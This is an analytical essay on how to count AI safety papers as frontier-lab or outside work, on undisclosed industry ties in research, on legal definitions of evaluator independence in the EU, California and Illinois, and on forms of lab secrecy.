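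The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the database didn't recognize every company. In computer science, another 15.2% of the combinations were between a university and an organization of unknown type. When Hottenrott and colleagues checked 100 of the unknown organizations in all fields, about 20 were companies. At that rate, the share for computer science would rise from 4.2% to about 7%. But some authors list two employers only because they changed jobs while an article was in progress, which makes joint posts look more common than they are.

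These rates are a weak guide to AI safety today. The sample comes from journals, whereas AI safety researchers publish much of their work at conferences or online without a journal. The sample also ends in 2019, before Barak joined OpenAI. The Columbia students could give a more relevant figure from their own data by counting authors who listed both a lab and a university on the same paper.

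## Counting safety papers as lab work or outside work

Many safety papers have both lab and outside authors, so a paper count that measures how much safety research outsiders do depends on who gets credit for these joint papers.

Suppose a paper has *n* authors, and *a* of them work at frontier labs. The table gives the usual rules.

| Rule | When the paper is lab work |
|---|---|
| Any-author | *a* is at least 1 |
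| Lab-only | *a* equals *n* |
| First-author | The author named first works at a lab |
| Majority | *a* is more than half of *n* |
| Fractional | The labs get *a*/*n* of the paper, and everyone else gets the rest |

Labs get their highest total under the any-author rule and their lowest under the lab-only rule. The other three rules give totals between these two or equal to one of them, since a lab needs at least one author on a paper to get any credit and gets full credit if it employs all the authors. If 100 papers each have three university authors and one lab author, who is listed last, labs get credit for all 100 under the any-author rule, 25 under the fractional rule, and none under the lab-only rule or the remaining two.

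The best counting rule depends on the question. Technology companies generally require their scientists to get approval before publishing, so the any-author rule is a reasonable guide to how many papers a lab could have held back. Fractional counting better measures how much of the work outsiders did, although it gives equal credit to someone who ran the experiments and someone who commented on a draft. The majority rule is a compromise. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to mark its references, calling a paper industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or more than half of its authors work at one.

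### Four joint papers under each rule

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they behave erratically. They gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of the error that came from variance. The researchers therefore expect some future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

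The paper has five authors. Alexander Hägele lists the Anthropic Fellows Program and EPFL, a Swiss university. Aryo Pradipta Gema lists the same program and the University of Edinburgh. Henry Sleight is at Constellation, and Ethan Perez and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein are at Anthropic.

This is a lab paper under the any-author rule because Perez and Sohl-Dickstein are at Anthropic, but not under the lab-only rule, because Sleight is an outsider. The results under the other rules depend on whether the two fellows count as Anthropic researchers. If they don't, the first author and most of the authors are outsiders, and Anthropic gets 40% of the credit. If they do, the first author and most of the authors are from the lab, and Anthropic gets 80%. The fellows' status is unclear from the paper. Hägele, the first author, gives his EPFL address for correspondence, and Sohl-Dickstein gives his Anthropic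 address.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) also has a fellow as first author, but Jifan Zhang lists only the Anthropic Fellows Program, so he can't be counted under a university. The paper used hundreds of thousands of prompts that force a model to choose between two values, such as following instructions and giving honest business advice. It found that when OpenAI's models disagreed sharply with one another, all of them were much more likely to break OpenAI's published rules for their behavior. Two of Zhang's co-authors are at Anthropic, Sleight is at Constellation, and John Schulman is at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup. Anthropic's share is therefore 40% or 60%, depending on whether Zhang counts as Anthropic. A count of all AI companies would add another 20 points for Schulman.

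Researchers with two affiliations also make papers hard to classify. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI and human flourishing, has 16 authors. Eight list only Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and a ninth, Shamil Chandaria, lists both Oxford and Google DeepMind. Counting him as a lab author raises the frontier labs' share from exactly half to a 56% majority.

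*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which compares the literatures of AI safety and AI ethics, has two authors. Bálint Gyevnár is at Carnegie Mellon, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh is at both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind. Someone counting papers by affiliation could credit Google DeepMind with half of this one or none of it, depending on how they treat Kasirzadeh's two affiliations.

| Rule | Hägele and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Laukkonen and colleagues | *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* |
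|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-author | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Lab-only | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| First-author | Depends on the fellow | Depends on the fellow | Outside | Outside |
| Majority | Depends on the fellows | Depends on the fellow | Depends on the dual post | Outside |
| Lab share, fractional | 40% or 80% | 40% or 60% | 50% or 56% | 0% or 50% |

The any-author and lab-only rules are easy to apply to these four papers, but they give opposite answers for each one. Under the rules that weigh each side's contribution, the answer depends on decisions about one or two people.

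Author lists are an especially poor guide to work that evaluators do with the labs they test. The three-author report on the Hugging Face attack counts as outside work under every rule, even though OpenAI influenced its scope and text. If an OpenAI employee had been a fourth author, the same investigation would have counted as lab work under the any-author rule, and OpenAI's fractional share would have risen from zero to a quarter.

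### How to classify the Anthropic Fellows Program

There are good reasons to treat fellows as outsiders. Anthropic has said they are not officially its employees, and many of them keep a university affiliation. Hägele and colleagues also didn't need internal access for their experiments. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models, all sold to the public, as well as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models. They also trained some small models of their own.

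On the other hand, Anthropic pays for their work and its staff supervise it. A lab that hired a university group on the same terms would strongly influence the results, whatever affiliation the papers listed.

I would not give each fellow half to the lab and half to the university, as some counters might be tempted to do.

A general count of safety papers should put fellows in a category of their own and give totals with them counted as lab researchers and as outsiders. Fellows belong with the lab when the question is who sets the research agenda, but with outsiders when it is who would lose out if labs restricted their internal systems to staff. Counting a fellow's paper as half lab work would suggest that the fellow is half an employee, which is not true of their funding or their contract.

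Software often classifies the researchers instead. A program that searches affiliations for company names would probably find "Anthropic" in "Anthropic Fellows Program" and classify the fellow as industry. It would find no company name in "MATS", although the two programs share most of their Anthropic mentors. Two newcomers with the same Anthropic mentor could therefore be classified differently.

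### Strauss and colleagues' comparison of companies and universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared safety research at companies and universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 through March 2025 and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability, first by keyword and then with an OpenAI model. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The peer-reviewed version (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) has the same title and uses the same sample.

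| Safety and reliability papers | Six universities | Five companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Fractional | 438 | 255 | 37% |

The companies' share rises under fractional counting because Strauss and colleagues gave credit only to the 11 institutions they tracked. Authors from anywhere else reduced a paper's credit without adding to any institution's total. The rise is therefore not evidence that company employees did more than their share of the work on joint papers.

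Suppose a study includes Google and Stanford but not Oxford, and it counts two papers with four authors each. Google employees wrote one, and two Stanford researchers and two Oxford researchers wrote the other. Whole counting gives Google and Stanford one paper each, so Google's share is 50%. Fractional counting, which divides each paper equally among its authors, gives Google 1 and Stanford 0.5, and leaves out Oxford's 0.5. Google's share rises to 67%, though its employees wrote no more. In the real data, the universities kept 55% of their whole-paper total under fractional counting and the companies kept 67%, so the universities probably had more co-authors at institutions outside the study.

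It is unclear how Strauss and colleagues counted papers with authors at both a tracked company and a tracked university. The whole-paper totals add up to exactly 1,178. They may have put each joint paper in a single column, but they don't explain how they would have chosen it. Or they may have counted a joint paper once for each institution, as their appendix suggests when it says that they kept distinct pairs of papers and institutions. In that case, a paper by authors at MIT and Google would appear twice, and there would be fewer than 1,178 different papers.

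The five companies' share of authorship in this sample is between 22% and 37%, depending on how many different papers it contains. If there are 1,178, the companies' authors account for 255 of them, or 22%. There can't be fewer than 693, because no paper can earn more than one unit of credit, and at that minimum the companies' share is 37%.

Strauss and colleagues also assigned each author to one institution. If an author listed several, they chose one that they tracked, or the first one listed if they tracked none of them. This favors the labs whenever the author's university isn't one of the six in the study. A paper on which Boaz Barak listed Harvard and OpenAI would count toward OpenAI, and one on which Roger Grosse listed Toronto and Anthropic would count toward Anthropic. Kasirzadeh's two employers are both in the study, so the stated rule doesn't determine which one her papers would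 count toward.

The sample has no nonprofits, and it would miss any paper written solely by METR, Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute or a university outside the six. The 33% and 37% figures are therefore shares of 11 institutions' output, not the whole field's. Leaving out companies such as Amazon and xAI skews the sample the other way, but the missing outsiders are probably more numerous. Some of MATS's 220 or so papers have lab authors and many appeared after this sample ended, but 220 is still substantial next to the companies' 383.

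Strauss and colleagues also used different sources for lab and outside work. OpenAlex, the database that supplied most of the papers, had none from Anthropic, so they collected work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including research blog posts. This gives those two labs credit for short pieces, while nobody collected similar pieces that professors might have on their websites. The researchers didn't collect papers from Meta's website, which they say probably makes them underestimate the companies' impact.

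The companies produced 30% of all the generative AI research in the sample, counted fractionally, but received 60% of the citations. Within safety, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Citation totals can depend on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues note that they seem to have missed the full version of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all of OpenAI's work in the sample.

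Strauss and colleagues mainly looked at what each side studied. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while academics did most of the work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Counted fractionally, universities produced 53 papers on misinformation and companies produced eight. These are keyword counts and some are tiny, so the exact ratios mean little, but the gap on misinformation is too wide for the counting problems above to explain easily.

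### Joint papers in the wider AI literature

Much larger studies exist for AI as a whole. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2024. Of these, 16,226 (27.65%) had at least one author with an industry affiliation, but only 1,574 (2.68%) had industry authors alone. About 90% of the papers with an industry author were joint papers. Industry's share of the field can therefore be accurately reported as more than a quarter or less than 3%, depending on whether joint papers count.

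Bosten and Kleinberg labeled affiliations by searching for company names and for terms such as "University". They grouped universities, research institutes and nonprofits as non-industry, so they would count METR as academic, whereas Strauss and colleagues would leave it out. They found industry authors on 35% of papers at EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference, but on only 18% of workshop papers.

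In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) studied 20,549 papers published between 2010 and 2023 at AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences. They took affiliations from the papers themselves, because the usual databases cover conferences badly, and spent about 35 hours checking doubtful institutions by hand. They found 1,919 joint industry-academia papers and 18,353 with no company involved, which leaves at most 277 by companies alone.

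Yamauchi and Katsurai also counted first authors on the joint papers. Universities and companies were even in 2010, but universities have supplied about 80% of first authors for most of the period since. They conclude that academia leads these collaborations. That may be right, but a doctoral student on an internship may list a university and come first on a project that the company designed. Hägele's paper would count as university-led if the software picked up the EPFL affiliation. The 80% figure shows that university people do most of the writing, and probably most of the experiments, but it is weaker evidence about who chose the question.

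The figure may also not apply to safety research at the frontier labs. Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba wrote the most joint papers in this sample, with more than 500 each. Google had 57, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made the top ten. A company with a large internship program and close ties to Chinese universities may work differently from Anthropic.

Yamauchi and Katsurai then trained a language model to distinguish the abstracts of joint papers from those of papers without company authors. It was right only 61% of the time on a balanced sample, where guessing would be right about half the time. They conclude that the content differs little, but a model that reads abstracts could easily miss a difference in which results the authors chose to publish.

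*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) classified AI preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. Of 44,832 preprints from 2025, 18,335 had only academic authors, 2,594 had only industry authors and 7,441 had both. The other 16,462 had affiliations that the software couldn't resolve, and the table leaves them out.

| Study | Papers | Any industry author | Industry authors only | Joint papers as a share of industry papers |
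|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosten and Kleinberg, language processing, 2000–2024 | 58,687 | 28% | 2.7% | 90% |
| Yamauchi and Katsurai, two AI conferences, 2010–2023 | 20,549 | At most 11% | At most 1.3% | At least 87% |
| *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, AI preprints, 2025 | 28,370 | 35% | 9% | 74% |

If none of the unresolved preprints had an industry author, the share of all preprints with at least one would be 22%, and if all of them did, it would be 59%. Neither extreme is likely, but a study that leaves more than a third of its papers unclassified can't estimate the industry share very precisely.

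Some researchers have stopped using the lab-only category. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. Only 11 of the 400 hand-coded papers used to develop the method had industry authors alone, too few to test whether the model could recognize such papers, so the researchers used the any-author rule instead. The study found no systematic difference in how well academic and industry papers documented their experiments. That result is hard to interpret, because if nine in ten industry papers also have academic authors, the comparison is largely between academics with company co-authors and academics without them.

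### Claims that hold under different rules

Several studies have found that companies write few AI papers entirely by themselves, under 3% of those at the conferences and about 9% of preprints with known affiliations. Safety research at the frontier labs may be an exception. Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies they studied and universities, and the Columbia students thought the labs were insular for their size. Both groups could have missed partners (Strauss and colleagues tracked only six universities), but their agreement is a reason not to assume that 90% of lab safety papers are joint.

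The claim that outsiders write most safety papers is also fairly well supported. The companies' share of Strauss and colleagues' sample is well below half whether papers are counted whole or fractionally, and adding nonprofits and other universities to the sample would probably lower it. This doesn't show that outsiders have more influence, because a small number of lab papers attract a large share of the citations.

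The largest single producer of safety papers is also likely to be a lab. In Strauss and colleagues' fractional count, Google DeepMind published more than any university. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an older mapping by ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, used a much broader definition of safety and found a similar result. It estimated that about 45,000 safety-related articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of AI research, and that Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most. However, Carnegie Mellon moved to the top when ETO counted only highly cited articles, whereas citations favored the labs in Strauss and colleagues' data. The labs' lead in influence therefore seems to depend on how broadly a study defines safety, and perhaps on whether it focuses on generative AI.

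The trend is much less certain. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the industry share in language processing peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Coakley and colleagues found that the industry share at their five conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. Among preprints with known affiliations, the share fell from 38% in 2021 to 35% in 2025. All three analyses used the any-author rule, so they disagree because they covered different sets of papers.

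A lab's share of published safety papers can also fall because it does less safety research or because it publishes less of what it does. Strauss and colleagues found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that the company might be holding back research for competitive reasons. If labs are withholding more of their research, they could do more safety work every year while their share of published papers shrank, and outsiders would appear to be doing more of the field's work.

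A more complete count would start with a corpus that includes nonprofits, such as the 1,780 safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have made public, and would record fellowships and dual posts separately. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered part of that corpus from the websites of 35 chosen labs and researchers, so each institution's total would partly depend on which ones they chose.

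## Undisclosed industry ties and their effect on research

Author lists show only where people work when a paper comes out. A researcher whose grant from a lab ended last year, or who has written several papers with a lab's staff, looks like an outsider in any count based on those lists. Finding these ties requires checking each author's past funding and coauthors.

### Hidden ties in social media research

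*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best measurement of undisclosed industry ties, although it concerns social media platforms and not AI labs. It covers 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The researchers looked for any year in which one of the 1,210 authors had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them, or collaborated with their employees. They used the OpenAlex database and the companies' public lists of grants and fellowships, then checked every job and funding tie against another source.

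A tie counted if it fell within the period covered by the journal's policy on competing interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. A paper counted as tied if any of its authors had a tie. Money from any of the four companies counted, even if the paper was about another company's platform, because findings about one platform can matter to its rivals.

| Where the tie shows up | Share of the 295 papers |
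|---|---|
| An author works for one of the companies | 8% |
| The paper declares a competing interest | 13% |
| Anywhere in the paper, including notes on funding | 20% |
| Public records of the authors' past | 49% |
| Known ties of an author or an editor | 66% |
| Estimate that includes anonymous reviewers | 80% |

Fewer than half of the papers with an industry tie gave any indication of it. Among the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

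The 49% figure covers more than company-funded research. A paper on which one of six authors had worked with a Google employee three years earlier counts the same as a paper that Meta paid for. Past collaboration was the most common tie, followed by funding, and only 21% of authors had any tie.

The ties were also concentrated among a small share of authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted the years in which each author was funded by or collaborated with each company, so a year with two companies counted twice. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of these years, and one author had 33. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. An editor looking for an experienced reviewer with no ties to the platforms would have had few people to ask.

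Public records miss a lot of company funding. The researchers tested this using the CVs of the 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, because academics' CVs often list grants that companies never announced. Published acknowledgements and the companies' own lists together covered only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The sample is small, and the plausible range is 5% to 25%. Still, it suggests that the true share of papers with a tie is above 49%. That share can't rise in proportion to the missing funding, partly because much of the money probably went to people who already had a visible tie.

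The 80% estimate is weaker. About 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named had recent ties, and the researchers assumed that anonymous reviewers were similar. But reviewers who let journals publish their names may be unusual. A review by someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee also involves very little industry influence. More worryingly, 11% of the papers that editors with industry ties handled were by those editors' own recent co-authors, a conflict that journals expect editors to avoid. The researchers found no such cases among editors without ties.

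The researchers disclosed some ties of their own. Google and Meta had paid for accommodation when two of them attended conferences, and a research center that both belong to had received money and cloud credits from Microsoft.

These percentages can't be applied directly to alignment research, and existing counts of safety papers can't replace them because those counts rely on author lists. A study of alignment papers that used the same definitions might well find ties on more than half of them, since many people enter the field through a fellowship and publish with a mentor from a lab. That study would be harder to do, because Anthropic doesn't publish a list of its fellows, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to name everyone who receives API credits.

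### Company funding in AI papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower measure, the funding that authors acknowledge in their papers. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and takes its funding data from Scopus, a publication database that extracts funders' names from acknowledgements. It classifies 3,136 of more than 78,000 funders as companies. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when the data end. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the version of Scopus used didn't include it.

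| | Company funding | Other funding | No funding listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| h5-index | 570 | 893 | 380 |
| Average age of the papers they cite | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |

The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with another funder. Gnewuch and colleagues emphasize a larger gap, reporting that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. Company-funded papers had an h5-index of 570, meaning that 570 of them had at least 570 citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a paper with another funder needed 893. The medians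 are a fairer comparison because the threshold for the percentages rises as a group gets bigger, which favors small groups.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations. Funding type therefore accounts for about 1.8% of the variation, the square of the correlation, and not 13.3% as the paper states. Company-funded papers get more citations on average, but funding type is a very weak predictor of how many citations a paper has.

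The evidence that company-funded research is insular is also thin. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more often than the average for all funding types, which Gnewuch and colleagues call moderate. The equivalent gap was larger for papers with other funders and for unfunded papers. Company-funded papers also cited newer work than unfunded papers did, but only by about three months. That difference could simply be because 31% of the company-funded papers were about language processing, a field that was changing quickly.

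These comparisons depend on authors acknowledging their funders, and the check of editors' CVs suggests that many don't. Some papers in the table's other two columns probably had company support too, so the real differences could be larger. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on ethics and social effects in top AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. Ethics research is closer to alignment research than social media research is, but it is also the literature most likely to criticize the companies.

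### What ties can do to research

Neither study shows that a company changed anyone's conclusions. Ties could affect a body of research by influencing who does it, which topics they study or what they find, and each of these effects needs its own evidence.

Industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers who already agree with it, can shift a literature noticeably. Suppose that 100 people study why falsehoods spread online. Half blame users, half blame platform design, and each writes one paper a year. A company then funds 20 of those who blame users, which lets each of them write two papers a year. Researchers who blame users now write 70 of the 120 papers, or 58%, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing each person's conclusions before and after the funding would not reveal this effect. Detecting it would require comparing the earlier work of the funded researchers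 with that of similar researchers the company passed over.

Some evidence links industry ties to the topics researchers study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the social media papers into five groups by the references they shared. Industry ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and less common in research on how platforms work. They were about as common as expected in the other three groups, on mental health, political behavior and social networks. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this kind of pattern "industrial distraction", in which a company supports real research on causes other than its own product. Coca-Cola, for instance, has funded research on inactivity as a cause of obesity.

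However, researchers who model the structure of networks may need less from the companies than those who run experiments on users, and the study can't rule that out. It also can't show whether companies moved people to new topics or found people already working on them.

To show that ties alter findings, researchers have to compare answers to the same question, as they have done in other fields. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, and reviews by authors with soda industry funding were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. These comparisons can't separate the effect of funding on the work from the selection of people who already doubted the link.

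The strongest example from technology research is about statistical thresholds. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers accepted a threshold of 0.1 in a study of benefits to well-being. A joint study with academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter method that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. Leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the team judged the effect not significant. The corrected value would still have met the threshold used in the well-being study.

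The correction was good practice, and different teams may have had ordinary reasons for their choices. The example shows how a company could get favorable findings without anyone falsifying data, but not how often this happens.

In alignment research, the best way to test whether industry ties affect results would be to have researchers with and without ties to a lab evaluate the same model, then compare their findings.

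### The case for working with labs

Defenders of these ties can reply that labs fund and hire strong researchers, whose papers would attract attention anyway. Gnewuch and colleagues note that companies recruit students and professors who already have established networks. Companies also produce tools that other researchers have to cite, such as PyTorch, Meta's widely used machine-learning library. An academic with six papers in *Nature* and *Science* is someone a company would want to work with, so prominence could lead to industry ties rather than result from them.

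This explanation doesn't fit the misinformation papers very well. They had the most industry ties but received half as many citations each as the papers on how platforms work. If companies had simply backed the research that other scientists found most interesting, the opposite would be more likely. But this compares only two topics, and citation habits differ between subjects. A more convincing test would match researchers who had similar records before any of them had a tie, then check whether those who formed ties did better afterwards.

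A better reply is that access improves the research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept this and don't want a firewall between universities and companies, because collaboration gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get and helps turn their ideas into products and policies. In AI, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could have learned very little without OpenAI's transcripts.

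A company that gives researchers access can also set the conditions of their work. For the 2020 election research, Meta worked with two academic leads who already had ties to the company, and every experimental design needed Meta's approval. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Researchers later learned that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the election, which reduced the amount of it during the study. The team hadn't disclosed this when it published its results, so reviewers and editors couldn't take it into account. Even a study with excellent data may therefore reflect conditions that the company has changed.

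Labs could do the same with AI evaluations, for example by giving testers a version of a model with stronger safeguards than the one their own staff use. This is a reason for evaluators to seek more access rather than refuse it, so that they can check which version they have.

### Legal definitions of independence

Governments have begun to define what makes an evaluator independent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers developers of the most advanced models, requires signatories to use independent external evaluators as well as their own, with two exceptions. A company can skip external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business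 days, and found no one qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

The chapter defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organization with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be free from the company's control in reaching conclusions, including through contracts and conflict-of-interest policies.

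California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. One, reproduced in *SB 813* (2026) on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy, lets the state officially recognize independent verification organizations, which assess the risks of AI systems. The other, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The law firms Latham & Watkins and Morrison Foerster explain its terms in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, respectively.

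| Rule | Money | Other conditions | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No financial dependence | No operational or management dependence, and free from the company's control | Signatories must use external evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 813 | Market-rate pay allowed, but not pay that depends on the results | No operational or management dependence, and free from the company's control | No developer has to hire an auditor |
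| California AB 1405 | No financial interest likely to impair independence | No business, employment or other relationship likely to impair it, and no job-seeking during the audit | Auditors must register from 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the results | Demonstrated competence in frontier model safety | Yearly audits from 2028 |

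California's SB 813 closely follows the EU's wording but drops the word "financial" from the list of forbidden dependencies. Instead, the state must consider whether financial relationships affect an auditor's judgment. This test is looser and perhaps more realistic, since auditors in most industries depend on fees from the companies they audit. A small auditor that earned 80% of its income from one lab would probably fail the EU's test, while in California the result would depend on how well the auditor managed the conflict. The state has until January 2028 to work out the criteria.

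The Illinois rule would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the lab. It is less clear whether the rule would exclude a consulting firm that runs a joint business with the lab, as Accenture does with Anthropic, or a university group with a grant from the lab. That will depend largely on how regulators and courts interpret "financial interest".

The California legislature softened AB 1405. An earlier version would have barred people from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, and from taking a job there within 12 months after the audit. The legislative summary of the final version mentions neither ban, only a rule that auditors can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. The general rule on employment relationships might still exclude a recent employee.

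### A grantee, a former fellow and a credit holder under the EU code

Suppose a lab that has signed the EU code is considering three people as external evaluators of its next model. All three have the technical skills and would agree to protect confidential information, as the code requires of evaluators who need access to it.

The first is a university researcher with a grant from the lab. The code forbids financial dependence but not every payment, so whether she qualifies depends on the size and terms of the grant. If it covers one student in a group of 15, she could lose it without much trouble and would probably qualify. If it pays most of the group's salaries and comes up for renewal next year, she depends on the lab and shouldn't qualify. The code sets no threshold between these cases. It also covers only ties to the company whose model is being evaluated, so a grant from Anthropic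 would not disqualify her from evaluating an OpenAI model. Under the rule that Bak-Coleman and colleagues used, money from a competitor would count as a tie.

The former fellow finished a four-month program at the lab last spring and now works at a nonprofit that takes no money from labs. He would probably qualify, because the definition is in the present tense and has no waiting period. Yet the lab trained him and perhaps gave him his best reference, and he may hope for a job there. A journal whose disclosure rules cover the previous three years would expect him to disclose the stipend. Even the abandoned 12-month ban in AB 1405 might not have applied to him, since Anthropic says its fellows aren't officially employees.

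The easiest case is the person who received $1,000 in API credits, an amount unlikely to influence anyone. Under the code, companies are to give evaluators enough access, time and computing power, so using the lab's systems for the evaluation can't count as dependence. Otherwise, no evaluator would qualify. An organization whose other research also relies on the lab's free credits is a harder case. If it couldn't afford to continue without them, the definition could be read to count it as operationally dependent.

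None of these tests covers co-authorship with the lab's staff, which was the most common tie in the social media study. Someone who had published five papers with a lab's alignment team could be independent under the EU definition and still have an obvious reason not to embarrass their co-authors. The requirement for a suitable conflict-of-interest policy could cover co-authorship, but only if the evaluator's organization chose to include it.

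However, a stricter definition could lead to less outside evaluation. The code calls for evaluators with real expertise in the risk they are testing, and many people with that expertise gained it at a lab or from someone who works at one. If the rules excluded all of them, a company could search for 20 business days, find nobody and release its model without any outside evaluation. A lab that disliked scrutiny might therefore welcome a very demanding standard of independence. For a specific technical test, it seems better to accept an expert with a disclosed tie than to have no outside evaluator.

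### Disclosure rules

Disclosure lets readers judge ties that a definition would miss, but the social media study shows that it works poorly when it depends on authors. The researchers found no sign that disclosure had improved over time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues had earlier noticed that Meta's research blog named more than 1,000 people who had received grants or fellowships from the company, while OpenAlex listed only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Some authors thanked a company for money and then declared no competing interests. The researchers don't think this was usually deliberate. They suspect that most academics consider these ties irrelevant to their choices.

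Proposed remedies include repeated prompts for authors and reviewers during publication, a database of competing interests shared between journals, and penalties such as retraction for authors who fail to disclose. Another proposal is for independent authors to state that they have had no funding, collaboration or employment with any social media company, because "no competing interests" is too vague and authors use it whether or not they have ties.

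The new laws require less disclosure. Under SB 813, each recognized organization must report annually on funding changes that bear on its independence. An organization can redact trade secrets and some other material, but normally has to explain what kind of information it removed and why. The requirement applies to organizations, not their staff, so an employee's earlier fellowship wouldn't have to be reported.

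Often no disclosure rule applies to alignment papers, because much of the work appears as preprints, blog posts and forum posts, and no editor asks about past industry ties. Authors could still state who paid for the project, who proposed it, and whether a lab could have stopped publication. Two or three sentences on this would tell readers more than an affiliation does.

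## Who would be shut out under different forms of secrecy

A researcher connected to a lab through a grant, a mentor or a shared paper might still be unable to continue their work if the lab became more secretive. That would depend on what the lab or a government decided to keep secret. The table separates four forms of secrecy, and a real policy could combine several of them.

| Form | What the rule does | Nearest precedent |
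|---|---|---|
| Withheld results | A lab keeps findings, or the evidence for them, out of print | Anthropic's redactions to METR's report in November 2026 |
| Restricted models | Only users whom the lab has vetted can use its strongest models | OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity features |
| Staff silence | Employees can't discuss their research with outsiders | OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, for reasons the two sides dispute |
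| State clearance | A government decides who may work on the strongest models or know how they work | American nuclear secrecy since the 1940s |

### Precedents for each form

In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AI companies had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, but that the leading labs had since stopped publishing their advances. He was writing about methods that make models more capable. Labs have less reason to hide safety research, which rarely helps a competitor build a stronger model and often improves the lab's reputation.

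Some safety research does help competitors, though. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report on how AI speeds up research to keep such details from other developers. In its October statement on evaluators, Anthropic added that some safety information could be useful to malicious actors, so it shows that information to a few evaluators, who publish their conclusions. This is a mild form of withholding, since METR could still tell readers what it had concluded and what was missing. A stricter lab could withhold the conclusions too, which would most affect studies that use internal evidence.

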